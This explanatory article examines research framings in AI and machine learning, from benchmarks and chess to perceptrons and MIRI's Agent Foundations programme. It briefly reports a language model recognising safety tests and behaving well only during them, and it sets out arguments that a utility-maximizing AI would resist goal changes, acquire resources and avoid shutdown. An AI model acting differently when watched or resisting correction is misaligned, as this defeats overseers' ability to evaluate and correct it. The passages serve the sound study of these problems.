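# Problem framings said to have misdirected AI safety and machine learning research

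## What a problem framing is and how it can misdirect research

A problem framing is a statement of what the problem is. It determines which questions people ask and which results they count as progress. Wedell-Wedellsborg and Wichmann (2021), in *To solve big issues like climate change*, give the example of an office building whose tenants complain that the elevator is slow. The owner could treat speed as the problem and consider a stronger motor or a new elevator, or treat the tedium of waiting as the problem and hang mirrors next to the elevator so that people notice the wait less. An engineer who spent a year on the motor might do excellent work on a question that mattered little to the tenants.

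Scientific fields have framings too. Critics have argued that several framings in artificial intelligence (AI) took up years of work without serving their stated aim, including some in AI safety, the research that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The people who did the work often disagree, sometimes with good reason.

### The basic terms

A research agenda is a programme of work that a group pursues under one framing. What the group cares about is often hard to observe, so most agendas rely on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. In machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples, the usual proxy is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, break a typical benchmark into a learning problem, a dataset with separate parts for training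 and evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a well-known early benchmark, the system must identify the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image. Current methods get about 99.87% right, and researchers regard MNIST as solved.

A benchmark score supports one narrow conclusion fairly well. Suppose a model f makes predictions on n held-back examples, each with an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ, and a rule ℓ gives the size of each error. The measured error is the average

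R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

This average is a good estimate of the error to expect on new examples from the same source if the model is independent of the evaluation examples and there are enough of those examples, drawn independently from one distribution. Broader conclusions, such as that the field is getting better at vision in general, require further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the scores M(F) of a set of models F justify the inference I only together with the assumptions A. Disputes about a proxy are mostly about these assumptions.

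In AI safety, the contested assumption is often that a score reflects something other than general capability, the ability that raises a model's scores across many unrelated tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this ability in *Safetywashing*. They collected language models' scores on twelve capability tests, put the tests on a common scale, and extracted the first principal component, the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. Among chat models, this component accounted for 70.8% of the variation. A model's capabilities score is its position along the component. The capabilities correlation of any other benchmark is the rank correlation, across models, between its scores and the capabilities scores. If a safety benchmark has a high capabilities correlation, a better score on it may mean only that the model is more capable.

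### How a framing steers work

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, thought that the members of a mature field agree above all on exemplars, which are past solutions they admire and imitate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that scientists draw new puzzles and ways to solve them from an exemplar, and judge proposed solutions by it. Students become committed to the shared approach as part of their training.

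Machine learning acquired a more explicit version of this arrangement after early AI researchers failed to deliver on ambitious promises. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose work the US defence research agency DARPA supported, set a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. DARPA officials had no good way to tell whether anyone was making progress. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, DARPA responded in the late 1980s by adopting the Common Task Framework, in which competitors train systems on public data and a referee scores them on data the systems have not seen. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, report that researchers in speech recognition and machine translation, who had been getting results about twice a year, could then evaluate an experiment every hour.

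A student who enters such a field finds a dataset to download, a publishable question (can a new method beat the best score?), a metric for answering it, and skills that supervisors and employers recognise. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, drew on interviews, archives and computational analysis of the field's history. They credit benchmarking with clarifying what researchers were supposed to do, bringing in new talent quickly and giving clear signals of progress. But they also find that the same system discouraged researchers from exploring approaches other than ever-larger neural networks.

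Part of that burden falls on anyone with a rival idea. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that such a person has to introduce the idea while also showing competitive results on metrics designed for the established approach. The established methods have benefited from years of tuning and shared software. Researchers have to do much of that work again for a new method before the comparison is fair.

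Rising scores, then, show that people are getting better at the task. They leave open whether the task serves the aim.

### Four ways a framing goes wrong

A framing may pose a question that doesn't bear on the aim of the research. For years machine learning researchers tested their methods on a few small datasets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, including one for classifying iris flowers. Raji and colleagues quote the complaint of Kiri Wagstaff, a machine learning researcher, that "legions" of researchers had sought the best iris or mushroom classifier with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. A defender could reply that nobody was trying to help botanists, and that the irises were a toy problem, which researchers study in the hope that the solution carries over to a more complex real one. That reply is fair if the solution does carry over, which somebody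 has to check. The same fault can occur in security research, where a framing includes a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. If the attacker it describes is unrealistic, a defence designed against that attacker may protect no one.

Researchers can also pose a question in a form that has no answer. Lotfi and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Chouldechova that, under reasonable assumptions, several standard fairness criteria cannot all hold at once, so a team looking for a predictor that meets all of them will fail however good its engineers are. Without such a proof, it is much harder to tell whether a question has an answer. In the Fragile Families Challenge, competitors tried to predict young people's life outcomes, and all the models did poorly. Such outcomes may be unpredictable in principle, but Freiesleben and Zezulka observe that a small sample or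 missing variables could also explain the poor results. Some safety research faces a similar uncertainty. Lotfi and colleagues note that prominent researchers call for technical guarantees of safety while conceding that nobody knows whether such guarantees exist.

Sometimes the research question is sound, but the proxy measures something else. Construct validity is how well a test measures the property its makers say it measures. A test with low construct validity can give a high score to a system that lacks the property. The concept comes from psychology, where researchers study traits they cannot observe directly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is among the recent works to stress that construct validity is a matter of degree and depends on several kinds of evidence. According to the paper, a benchmark can return the same score every time and still cover its target badly.

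An example from AI safety is the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour contrary to its developers' intentions, fell to 0% on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well during them. When researchers partly suppressed that recognition by altering the model's internal activity, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

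It is uncertain how common the fault is, but many benchmark designers give readers little way to check for it. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity. Most papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. The percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. A benchmark without a written justification may also still be a good one.

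Finally, a proxy can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about monetary policy, where a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. Unlike a measure that lacks construct validity, such a proxy may have worked well until people began to aim at it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should now lie. Developers who optimised for a test full of such admissions would get a very high score but miss strategic deception.

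People who aim at a measure often have different purposes from those who made it. DARPA wanted scores so it could decide what to fund. Researchers later read scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as evidence of progress toward general-purpose AI. A company can use a safety score in its marketing. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. A benchmark with a high capabilities correlation makes this easy, because training a larger model tends to improve the score.

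### Unproductive compared with what

Almost any well-funded research agenda produces papers, software and trained people, so output alone is weak evidence that the agenda was productive. The loss from a bad framing is how much more progress the same people would have made toward the aim by working on something else. This loss is hard to measure because only the progress they did make is recorded.

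Lotfi and colleagues accept this difficulty, although it weakens their argument that the field's reliance on benchmarks drives out ideas whose value appears only later. They concede that nobody can observe the innovations that researchers never pursued. They appeal to conservation biology, where people accept the case for protecting biodiversity even though no one can say which lost species would have proved essential. This is a reasonable argument for maintaining several research agendas, but it helps much less in deciding whether a particular agenda wasted researchers' time.

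Judgments about whether a framing misdirected research have to rest on indirect evidence. Researchers can compare the results of any other groups that pursued the same aim under a different framing. They can also check whether an agenda's methods beat a baseline, a simple existing method that a new method must beat to be worth using, or whether a group moved faster after it changed course. All of these comparisons can mislead, because the groups, tools and available data also differ.

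Researchers had published neural approaches to machine translation by 1997, but statistical methods dominated for many years afterwards. Lotfi and colleagues themselves stress that neural translation became competitive only after computing power, data and training methods had matured. An earlier switch to neural methods might therefore have gained far less than their eventual success suggests.

Critics of a framing can also overrate the alternative, because researchers who abandon a poor framing do not automatically find a better one. Koch and Peterson describe the decades before benchmarking as a time of large grants, little oversight and many competing theories, and they judge that the competition became "unproductive tribalism".

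### Failed bets and misdirections

A research agenda is a misdirection if its framing kept researchers working toward results that could not serve its aim, or kept them from finding out whether the results served it. This differs from a failed bet, an agenda that people had good reason to try but that did not work out. The distinction depends on what researchers knew, or could have checked with reasonable effort, while they were doing the work, and that is hard to judge fairly once the outcome is known.

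The same failure can look like a failed bet or a misdirection. In the late 1950s Allen Newell and his collaborators proposed the General Problem Solver, a program they hoped would solve a range of problems and lead to a general theory of problem solving. Raji and colleagues note that when the project failed, people mostly blamed the implementation and did not question the goal of building a disembodied, general-purpose problem solver. The project was a failed bet if the implementation was at fault, but if the goal made no sense, a better implementation would have prolonged a misdirection.

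One agenda can also contain both a sensible bet and tactical errors. Google DeepMind's team calls the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks "one bet among several", which is compatible with the bet having been sensible. The team also admits to tactical errors in how it measured progress on sparse autoencoders, a tool for that reverse-engineering. Its remedy is to use proxy tasks, which have objective outcomes, are described without the agenda's own concepts, and test whether the agenda's methods help. A group's bet can still fail if it runs such tests early, but the group will probably find out sooner.

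### Four questions to ask of each case

The cases range from chess programs to tests of language models, and comparing them requires the same information about each.

1. *What was the stated aim?* The best evidence is what the researchers wrote at the start. Aims that people state afterwards tend to fit whatever they achieved.
2. *How much effort did the agenda absorb?* Money, people, papers and years all count, although complete figures are rare. A poor framing that occupied three people for a summer did a field little harm.
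3. *What did the work gain toward the aim?* By-products need separate treatment. Engineers developed graphics processors to render images, and the chips later made it feasible to train large neural networks. That was an enormous benefit, but it is no evidence that graphics research was a good way to study learning.
4. *Who objected, when, and with what alternative?* An objection from the time, together with an alternative that people could have taken up, is the strongest sign that they could have avoided the error. If the critic offered no alternative, it remains unclear what anyone should have done instead.

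## Chess, the imitation game and perceptrons in early AI, 1950 to 1997

### Chess as a model problem

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify the expensive computer time he was spending on chess at a Soviet physics institute. He replied that chess was the Drosophila of AI. Drosophila is the fruit fly that geneticists adopted because it breeds fast and thrives in a laboratory, and what they learned from it carried over to other species. Chess was supposed to be a toy problem of the same kind. The physicists kept complaining, and Kronrod eventually lost his post as director, according to Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*

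Early researchers hoped to learn about thinking from computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play the game. He liked its sharply defined rules and goal, and thought that success would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their concept of thinking. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon valued computer chess as a "deliberate attempt to simulate human thought processes", so a program had to find good moves by reasoning as a person would.

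A computer can't work out every possible chess game. With about 38 legal moves at each turn and 84 turns in a typical game, there are 38⁸⁴ lines of play, or more than 10¹³². Shannon described two ways to reduce the search. A Type A program examines more or less every move to a certain depth, while a Type B program follows only the promising moves, as a strong human player does. Shannon preferred Type B and expected Type A programs to be slow and weak, but the only method he described in detail, minimax, was Type A.

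A minimax program builds a tree of moves and replies down to its depth limit, then scores each final position with an evaluation function e. A simple one counts 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and subtracts Black's total from White's. The program then works backwards to find the value V of each earlier position s:

- V(s) = e(s) at the depth limit;
- V(s) = the largest V among the next positions, if White is to move;
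- V(s) = the smallest V among the next positions, if Black is to move.

Suppose White has two possible moves. Black's replies to the first lead to positions worth +1 and 0, and the replies to the second lead to −2 and +3. Black would choose 0 after the first move and −2 after the second, so White should play the first. A technique called alpha–beta pruning always gives the same answer but can score fewer positions. Once the program has calculated that the first move guarantees 0, it can reject the second as soon as it finds the −2 reply, without scoring the +3 position.

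A minimax program needs much knowledge of chess only in its evaluation function, so a faster computer makes it stronger without any new idea. Its main weakness is the horizon effect, in which a position looks good because the disaster lies one move beyond the depth limit. Type B programs sometimes discarded good moves, which was a worse problem. After the minimax program Chess 4.0 won the Association for Computing Machinery's first computer chess championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned Type B.

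Ensmenger argues that the culture around chess mattered as much as the algorithm. Chess already had numerical ratings, tournaments and a large library of recorded games, so chess researchers could show steady progress when much of AI could not. This was valuable in the 1970s, after a critical report by James Lighthill in Britain led to funding cuts. Computer chess eventually produced hundreds of papers and thousands of programs, but amateurs with home computers wrote many of the programs, so these totals overstate how much effort chess diverted from other AI research.

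### Deep Blue and the racing flies

On 11 May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It ran minimax on 30 processors with 480 custom chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts the human rate at two positions a second. The victory surprised many specialists. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admitted that a year earlier he had told his AI students such a victory was many years away.

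John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, was unimpressed. In a review for *Science*, McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, compared computer chess to a genetics in which researchers had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies to race. They would have some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He named three abilities that people use in chess and that computers would need for harder problems:

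- selecting a few promising moves to examine;
- rejecting a move because a similar move failed in a similar position;
- dividing the board into regions, analysing each one, and then considering how they interact.

Early programs had the first two, but programmers dropped both because raw speed won more games. They had never worked out how to program the third effectively.

McCarthy's alternative was to hold tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second per move on a standard machine, so that programs would win through better ideas rather than bigger computers. He proposed this after the race was over, but organisers could have tried it decades earlier. Jonathan Schaeffer and Mikhail Donskoy had already objected in 1989, calling the rise of minimax a "fall from grace" and saying it was unfortunate that the field had received such a powerful idea so early.

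The evidence that chess failed its original aim is fairly strong. Psychologists found that human players rarely look more than one or two moves ahead and rely heavily on pattern recognition, so minimax was a poor model of their thinking. Researchers came to treat tournament victories as the goal, though these had been a proxy for progress. Ensmenger concludes that computer chess produced little fundamental theory and blames the way minimax came to define the game. McCarthy would probably have agreed, since he praised several researchers who had used chess to study reasoning outside tournaments.

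In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, draws almost the opposite conclusion. He argues that over 70 years the most successful methods were general ones that could use ever more computation, above all search and learning, while building in human knowledge helped at first but later held progress back. He finds the same pattern in speech recognition, computer vision and the board game Go. On this view, the field learned something true and important from Deep Blue, and the researchers who dismissed it as "brute force" were bad losers.

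Go provides a partial test of the two readings. McCarthy wrote in 1997 that Go programs were weak because dividing up the board was "absolutely necessary" for Go and nobody knew how to program it well. About 20 years later, programs surpassed the best human players. Sutton credits search at scale and an evaluation function that the program learned by playing against itself. Nielsen notes that one of these systems, AlphaZero, started with only the rules. Nobody had to hand-code a method for dividing up the board, although McCarthy's remarks suggested that someone would.

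But Deep Blue is an awkward example for Sutton, because its designers wrote much expert chess knowledge into the evaluation function, some of it drawn from games its predecessors had lost. Nielsen therefore considers it a hybrid of knowledge and search. Sutton concedes that learning played little part in it. Tournament chess gave researchers good evidence for the power of search, but did much less to develop the learning methods that Go required. The value of the effort depends largely on whether the aim was to understand human thought or to build capable machines.

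### The imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed another way to avoid arguing about the nature of thought. In the usual version of his 1950 imitation game, described in *Moving beyond the Turing Test* (French, 2012), an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person in separate rooms. Each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. If the interrogator cannot tell them apart, the computer counts as intelligent.

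Scholars disagree about Turing's aim. French takes the game as an operational definition of intelligence, replacing an obscure concept with a procedure. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* rejects this reading and points out that Turing wrote of a "game", which commentators later renamed a "test". In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford took him to be setting a concrete research goal. They also noticed that in Turing's text the machine takes the place of a man who is pretending to be a woman. A judge who followed those rules would be looking for differences between women and men, and might never suspect that a machine was playing.

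In the early 1990s, the Loebner prize turned the imitation game into a real contest. Shieber analysed the first round in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1993) and concluded that the competition had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. Contestants had an incentive to use tricks. The winning program was designed to mistype a word sometimes, then backspace and correct it at human speed. Some judges mistook a human participant for a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs.

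Hayes and Ford thought that such behaviour followed from the game's design. A machine passes when the judge fails to find a difference between it and a person, so a pass may mean that the machine is intelligent or only that the judge asked poor questions. The game also doesn't measure partial success. A program that seemed human in 90% of its remarks would nearly always lose, and its makers would learn little about whether they were making progress.

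Hayes and Ford compared AI with the history of flight. Early inventors copied feathers and flapping wings, which was reasonable while nobody understood how birds flew. The Wright brothers and others made progress by treating lift, stability, control and power as separate problems and solving each by whatever means worked. Hayes and Ford wanted AI researchers to do the same, and to aim at machines that extend human abilities instead of reproducing them. They complained that the Turing test led the field to disown its successes. Expert systems, which apply specialists' knowledge in a narrow domain, were useful products, but people called them failures because they worked only in that domain, a limit people accept in most other machines.

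The test probably did not absorb much research effort directly. Hayes and Ford themselves wrote that anyone who declared it an immediate research goal would probably not be taken seriously. Their evidence of harm is mainly a textbook that defined AI by the test, a magazine article that judged the field a failure by that standard, and their own observations of the profession. This makes a reasonable case that the test damaged AI's reputation, but a weaker one that it led to lost research. The test also had defenders, including Harnad (1992), who argued in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* that being indistinguishable from a person is a proper scientific criterion.

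Hayes and Ford's claim that a truly human-like program would be "nearly useless" has aged badly, since conversational programs are now among the most widely used AI products. They could fairly answer that people value these programs largely for inhuman qualities, such as speed and breadth of knowledge.

### AGI as a research goal

The closest current equivalent is the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the term gives a false impression of agreement. OpenAI has publicly defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But according to press reports that the paper cites, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to a system's ability to generate at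 least $100 billion in profits. A product could generate that much profit and still fall far short of the public definition.

The paper's other complaints also resemble those of Hayes and Ford. A vague goal makes it hard to say what an experiment would have to show. Researchers can appeal to "generality" and put off deciding which abilities matter and for whom, a habit the paper calls generality debt. It recommends pursuing many specific goals, dividing computing resources among them more evenly, and giving other disciplines and affected communities a say in choosing the goals.

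In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues tried to define AGI better, using levels modelled on the levels of driving automation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that such work might avoid some of the problems, but they object that people want AGI because it offers the field a single vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also argue that the word attracts hype however carefully it is defined.

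AGI has drawn far more money and computing power than the imitation game did, so if it is the wrong goal, much more would be wasted. But the paper does not estimate what researchers would have achieved by using those resources elsewhere. Defenders can also point out that developers who talk about AGI still test their systems on particular tasks, such as programming and mathematics, and have made rapid progress on them. Critics answer that high benchmark scores often fail to predict performance in real use.

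One cited historical example is the neglect of neural networks for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems. The usual explanation is Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Frank Rosenblatt, an American psychologist, developed the perceptron in the late 1950s because he wanted a machine that could learn to recognise patterns from examples. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. During training it adjusts its weights after each mistake. The main rival approach was symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit symbols according to rules. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who worked on symbolic AI at MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical analysis of perceptrons, in 1969.

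The best-known example of a perceptron's limits is exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A perceptron that computed it would have to satisfy four conditions:

| x₁ | x₂ | Exclusive-or | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the last row, so no choice of weights works.

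A drawing shows the same result. The four cases are the corners of a square, and the perceptron would have to separate the 1s from the 0s with a straight line. The two 1s are at opposite corners, as are the two 0s. The centre of the square is halfway between the 1s, so it must be on their side of the line. It is also halfway between the 0s, so it must be on their side too. The centre can't be on both sides, so no straight line separates the 1s from the 0s.

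Minsky and Papert proved much more than this. They studied perceptrons with a first stage of fixed detectors, each looking at no more than k inputs. They showed that to compute parity, which means deciding whether the number of active inputs is odd, at least one detector must look at all n inputs. Exclusive-or is the two-input case. Parity depends only on the number m of active inputs, so one can average the weights over every reordering of the inputs, which turns the perceptron's sum into a polynomial in m of degree at most k. To compute parity, this polynomial must cross the threshold at every step from m = 0 to m = n, or n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross at most k times, so k must be at least n. Minsky and Papert also found severe limits on perceptrons' ability to judge whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece.

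These theorems do not apply to networks in which further layers of units combine the outputs of earlier ones. Two intermediate units are enough to compute exclusive-or. The first outputs 1 when at least one input is active (x₁ + x₂ > 0.5), and the second outputs 1 when both are (x₁ + x₂ > 1.5). A final unit that subtracts the second output from the first, with a threshold of 0.5, gives the right answer in all four cases.

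The hard part was getting a network to learn such weights. When the final answer is wrong, it is hard to tell which intermediate unit caused the error, and if a unit's output jumps from 0 to 1, it is hard to tell whether a small change would help. Minsky and Papert suspected that extending perceptrons to more layers would be "sterile". They presented this as an intuitive judgement for others to confirm or reject, but it had far more influence than an untested guess deserved.

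### How much the book was to blame

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, questions the claim that Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) showed neural networks were hopeless. Researchers could and did interpret the book's proofs in different ways. In the familiar story, the book's verdict was clear, funding collapsed, and the field lost more than a decade. Olazaran argues that the "official" reading, that neural networks had to be abandoned, prevailed because symbolic AI was becoming an established field with its own funding and authority. After neural networks revived in the late 1980s, people rewrote the official history.

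If he is right, the book gave a respectable reason for a decision that also had other causes. According to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, an unsigned online history, one of them was that ARPA (now DARPA) supported symbolic AI on a much larger scale than the US Navy's research office supported Rosenblatt. Olazaran's longer study, *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (1993), discusses separately how the work ended in Rosenblatt's group, in Bernard Widrow's group and at the research institute SRI. Papert (1988) objected to his own part in the standard version, which he compared to a fairy tale, though he acknowledged that he was not a neutral witness.

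The revival came with backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986. It replaces the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight produces a small change in the network's error E. The chain rule of calculus then gives the effect of each weight on the error, working backwards from the output layer. Training repeatedly adjusts every weight by

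w ← w − η ∂E/∂w,

where η is a small step size. The method has no general guarantee of finding the best weights, but it can train a network with intermediate units to compute exclusive-or, and much larger networks to do far more.

In the perceptron case, unlike in chess, the possible misdirection came from critics, whose verdict turned researchers away from a line of work that later succeeded. Such a false alarm can do as much harm as a bad research agenda, though the harm is harder to judge in retrospect. Backpropagation might have appeared earlier if more people had been looking for a way to train multi-layer networks, but it is much less certain that the networks would have been useful. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that specialised neural hardware would have been unaffordable in the early decades of computing because it needed so much silicon.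 The argument is informal and lacks a detailed costing, but it fits what happened later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Sara Hooker's finding that the resurgence of neural networks in the 2010s depended on the wide availability of parallel processors, more than 20 years after researchers had a workable training method.

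## The superintelligent utility maximizer in early AI safety, 2000 to 2026

### An agent with a utility function

In 2000, more than a decade before the resurgence of neural networks, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded a small non-profit, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). At first they wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), they assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky looked into this assumption and concluded that he had been completely wrong. Around 2003 MIRI turned to what people now call the alignment problem, which is how to make a highly capable AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

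Nobody had a superintelligent AI to study, so MIRI and others borrowed a model from economics, the expected utility maximizer. This agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and beliefs about how likely each outcome is after each action. For each action, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. If a future AI works like this, its makers must choose a utility function whose highest-scoring outcome is one that people would want, and ensure that the AI keeps this function while it learns, rewrites its own code or builds other AIs.

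The model yields predictions about systems that don't exist yet. An AI whose utility function counts proved theorems has a reason to stop people from changing the function, because a version of itself that was indifferent to theorems would prove fewer of them. It also has a reason to acquire computers and money and to avoid shutdown, since these help it prove theorems and would help with almost any other goal. Researchers call such intermediate aims instrumental subgoals, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an influential account of them in 2008.

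Why expect a very intelligent AI to have a utility function at all? The usual answer starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns choices between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. The theorem assumes four things about an agent's preferences:

- completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent;
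- transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C;
- continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B;
- independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of them it prefers.

If all four hold, there is a utility function u that captures every choice the agent would make. Let lottery L give outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ, and let lottery M give it with probability qᵢ. Then the agent likes L at least as much as M if and only if

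Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢ u(xᵢ).

Coherence arguments are meant to show that agents lose by their own standards if their preferences break certain rules. Suppose someone holding an apple prefers a plum to an apple, a pear to a plum and an apple to a pear, and will pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps they will have the apple again and three pence less. A superintelligent AI would presumably notice losses like this and fix them, so many people in AI safety thought it sensible to model such an AI as an expected utility maximizer.

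### The mathematics MIRI pursued

From 2013 MIRI concentrated on a programme of mathematical research called Agent Foundations, which aimed to work out how a highly reliable agent would reason. One problem was how an AI could trust a successor. In the simplest version, an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that its action will achieve its goal. It is considering whether to build a more capable agent that follows the same rule. It can't predict what the successor will do in detail, so it needs a general argument:

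1. If the successor takes an action, then T proves that the action achieves the goal.
2. If T proves that an action achieves the goal, then the action does achieve it.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.

The agent can confirm step 1 by inspecting the successor's program. Step 2 looks harmless, since it amounts to trusting T's proofs, but the agent works in T and generally can't prove it there. The obstacle is a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement P,

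if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

T can prove "if P is provable in T, then P is true" only if T already proves P. The agent would therefore have to prove in advance that each action the successor might take achieves the goal, which is the work it was meant to delegate. When P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, this gives Kurt Gödel's result that if T is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

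The agent could give its successor a weaker formal system, one whose soundness it could prove in T. But each later successor would need a still weaker system, and a finite supply of such systems would eventually run out. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty and some partial solutions in 2013. They were studying a toy problem, since nobody expected a real AI to act only on formal proofs. They hoped a solution would teach researchers how an AI could keep its goals while improving itself.

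MIRI also worked on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. In 2015, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues studied an AI with a shutdown button. If the AI expects 10 units of utility from carrying on working and 2 if somebody presses the button, it would give up almost 8 units to keep people away from the button. If its designers raise the value of shutdown to 12, the AI will try to get somebody to press it. If they raise it to exactly 10, the AI expects the same utility either way, so it wouldn't give up even 0.01 units to repair a broken button or to fit buttons to the AIs it builds. The researchers found no utility function that met all their requirements and left the problem open.

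The programme's best-known result is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been settled, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI presented in 2016. Textbook probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. But before anyone has calculated a remote digit of π, it is sensible to give each possible digit a probability of about 1/10, even though logic allows only one answer.

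Logical induction simulates a market in which traders bet on mathematical statements, and the price of a bet is the statement's probability. The method sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If the prices kept failing to reflect a simple pattern in a sequence of digits, some trader could profit from it indefinitely, so the prices must eventually reflect the pattern. A reasoner using this method also learns to trust its own future beliefs, which resembles, in probabilistic form, the self-trust that Löb's theorem blocks. But the method is far too slow for practical use.

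### How outsiders and MIRI judged the work

Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, reviewed MIRI's Agent Foundations agenda in 2016 before deciding how much money to give MIRI. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results and received five. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part, and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. An exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on reasoning about one's own computations, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy concluded that the five results together matched what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years.

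The advisers' view of the agenda's relevance was more damaging, because most didn't think solving its problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Their intuition was that safety research should instead stay close to the most advanced machine learning.

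This objection was specific and came early, but the review had weaknesses:

- Several advisers were machine learning researchers, who could be expected to favour their own field.
- Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems for longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.
- At Open Philanthropy's request, the sample leaned towards newer staff.
- Logical induction was still unpublished, so no outside academic reviewed it.
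- MIRI had predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress.

Open Philanthropy described its doubts about the relevance of MIRI's research as tentative. It gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had also considered. A year later it increased its support to $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

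By then MIRI had moved its main effort to new projects, most of them unpublished. Soares, its executive director, had hoped to find practical foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the repeated adjustment of weights that trains neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that this project had "largely failed".

The statement is about the projects that began in 2017, not Agent Foundations as a whole. The same update lists other research separately, some of it with enthusiasm. One example is Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without fixing in advance the boundary between an agent and its environment. Another is Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one has considered.

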